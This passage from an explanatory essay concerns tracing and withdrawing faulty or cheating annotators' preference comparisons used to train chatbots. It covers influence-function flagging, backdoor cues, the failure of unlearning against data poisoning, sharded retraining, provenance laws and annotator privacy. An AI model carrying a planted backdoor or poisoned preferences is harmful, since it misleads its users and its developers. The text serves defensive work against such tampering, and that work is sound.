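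Min and colleagues then simulated two annotators. "Alice", an expert, judged 432 pairs of answers, and "Bob", a non-expert, judged 8,218. Both saw the same scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, but Bob gave them the wrong weights. The researchers adjusted his weights according to how his comparisons influenced the model's agreement with Alice, and his own agreement with her rose by 15.8%. This suggests a way to train honest annotators more than a way to catch dishonest ones. However, real annotators also differ in how they judge correctness itself, and few could revise their habits from thousands of influence scores.

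Annotator ID numbers could make the method far more useful by allowing flags to be counted for each annotator. Suppose the method flags 10% of good comparisons and 30% of bad ones. A single flag would prove little, but an annotator with 1,200 good comparisons should have about 120 flags, give or take 20, while one with 1,200 bad comparisons should have about 360. An honest annotator with unusual tastes could also collect many flags, so a high count is a reason to review the work but doesn't prove that it is bad.

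Fifty trusted comparisons were enough in these experiments, but they had to resemble the training data closely. With trusted examples from a different dataset, the 80% figure for length fell to 62%. The developer must also already know what fault to look for, because a developer who hasn't discovered a backdoor's cue can't write examples containing it. Influence functions are therefore more likely to help after someone has found a backdoor than before.

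### Removing the effect from a trained model

Deleting a comparison from a dataset does not change models that have already learned from it. Retraining without it is certain to remove its influence but takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts, known as unlearning, that adjust a trained model until it behaves as though it had never seen certain records.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of these shortcuts on image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the effects of the different kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. The experiments did not involve preference comparisons, but the results are discouraging because the methods were given the records to forget, so perfect tracing would not have helped.

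Removing faulty feedback by retraining is easier than removing most other data, because feedback is used late in training. A developer who has saved a copy of the model from before RLHF or DPO can restart from it without repeating the much more expensive pretraining. But this doesn't fix other models that have already trained on the faulty model's answers, so the record of each comparison has to list those models too.

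Training separate models on portions of the data, as Levine and Feizi did, also makes retraining faster. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into such portions, called shards, so that a developer can remove a record's influence by retraining only the model whose shard contained it. Depending on the task, this was between 1.4 and 4.6 times as fast as retraining everything.

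The saving depends on how the developer assigns records to shards. If it scatters annotator 417's comparisons at random over 20 shards, nearly every shard will contain some and need retraining. If it keeps each annotator's work together, it retrains only one of the 20. The advantage shrinks as the developer withdraws more annotators. Withdrawing ten would affect about eight shards on average, and withdrawing 50 would affect 18 or 19.

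Running 20 chatbots for every user is expensive, but a developer could divide only the reward model, which users don't run. The developer would still have to retrain the chatbot with the corrected scores.

### What standards and laws require

Existing standards mostly describe whole datasets. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards that cover where a dataset came from, how it was made and what others may do with it. Croissant, a format from the industry body MLCommons, has optional fields for the platform annotators used, their demographics and the number of annotations per item. A developer could extend either standard to cover individual comparisons, but neither requires this.

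Security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand went further in May 2025 with joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. They recommend tracking where data came from, keeping an unalterable log of changes, and using digital signatures to detect tampering. A developer that followed this advice for each comparison would have much of what it needs for a lookback. The guidance is voluntary, however, and a signature can show only that a comparison hasn't been altered since the annotator submitted it, not that the annotator read the answers.

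The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers broad categories such as public datasets, licensed data, user data and machine-generated data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, the types of labels and whether they contain personal information.

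None of these measures covers individual feedback records. A developer could comply with both laws and still be unable to trace even one comparison to the annotator who made it. Like the label on a bag of blood, the measures tell outsiders roughly what went into a product, but unlike the lookback rules, they don't require anyone to find and withdraw a bad contribution.

### Watching the people who give feedback

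An annotator's record can reveal far more than a blood donor's. A person who judges 1,200 pairs of answers about politics, religion or sex shows a lot about their own views, and a pseudonym protects them poorly if their comments or working hours identify them. Under the blood rules, the blood bank traces the donor and the hospital traces the patient. A similar division could partly protect annotators if the agency kept the list matching their numbers to their names and the developer saw only the numbers.

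Keeping records longer makes lookbacks possible but increases the damage from a leak. A developer needs the annotator number for as long as it uses the data or any model trained on it, and that could continue for years after the annotator has left. It has much less reason to keep screen recordings or keystrokes once it has checked the work.

Detailed monitoring can also make annotators' work worse. An annotator who knows the agency times each comparison may rush the hard ones or leave easy ones open on the screen to look careful. Santy and colleagues would expect tighter control to weaken whatever interest the person had in the task. Recording the pay terms and the version of the instructions does not create these problems, because it documents the employer's decisions rather than the worker's behaviour.

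Tracing feedback leads to an account, but one person may run several accounts or several people may share one. If one operator runs five accounts and the agency catches one, feedback from the other four stays in the data. If five people share an account and one of them cheats, a recall discards the honest work of the other four. The clusters of related internet addresses among MTurk workers suggest this is a practical problem. Identity checks and payment details can link accounts, but a determined cheat can borrow somebody else's documents, and the checks also make honest workers hand over more personal information to get a job.

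Agencies may also prefer not to look for cheating, because reporting it invites questions about everyone else they recruited and may force them to replace the work for free. Armour, too, was slow to report the infection in Lewisham. A contract could reduce the temptation to ignore cheating by charging an agency less for bad work it reports promptly than for bad work a customer discovers.

Accused annotators need protection as well, because people make mistakes when they try to recognise chatbot use by eye. Under the HIV rule, a blood bank quarantines donations after the first positive test and releases them if the more specific test is negative. An agency could likewise set the work aside, have someone else check a sample, and let the annotator respond before it dismisses them or withholds their pay.
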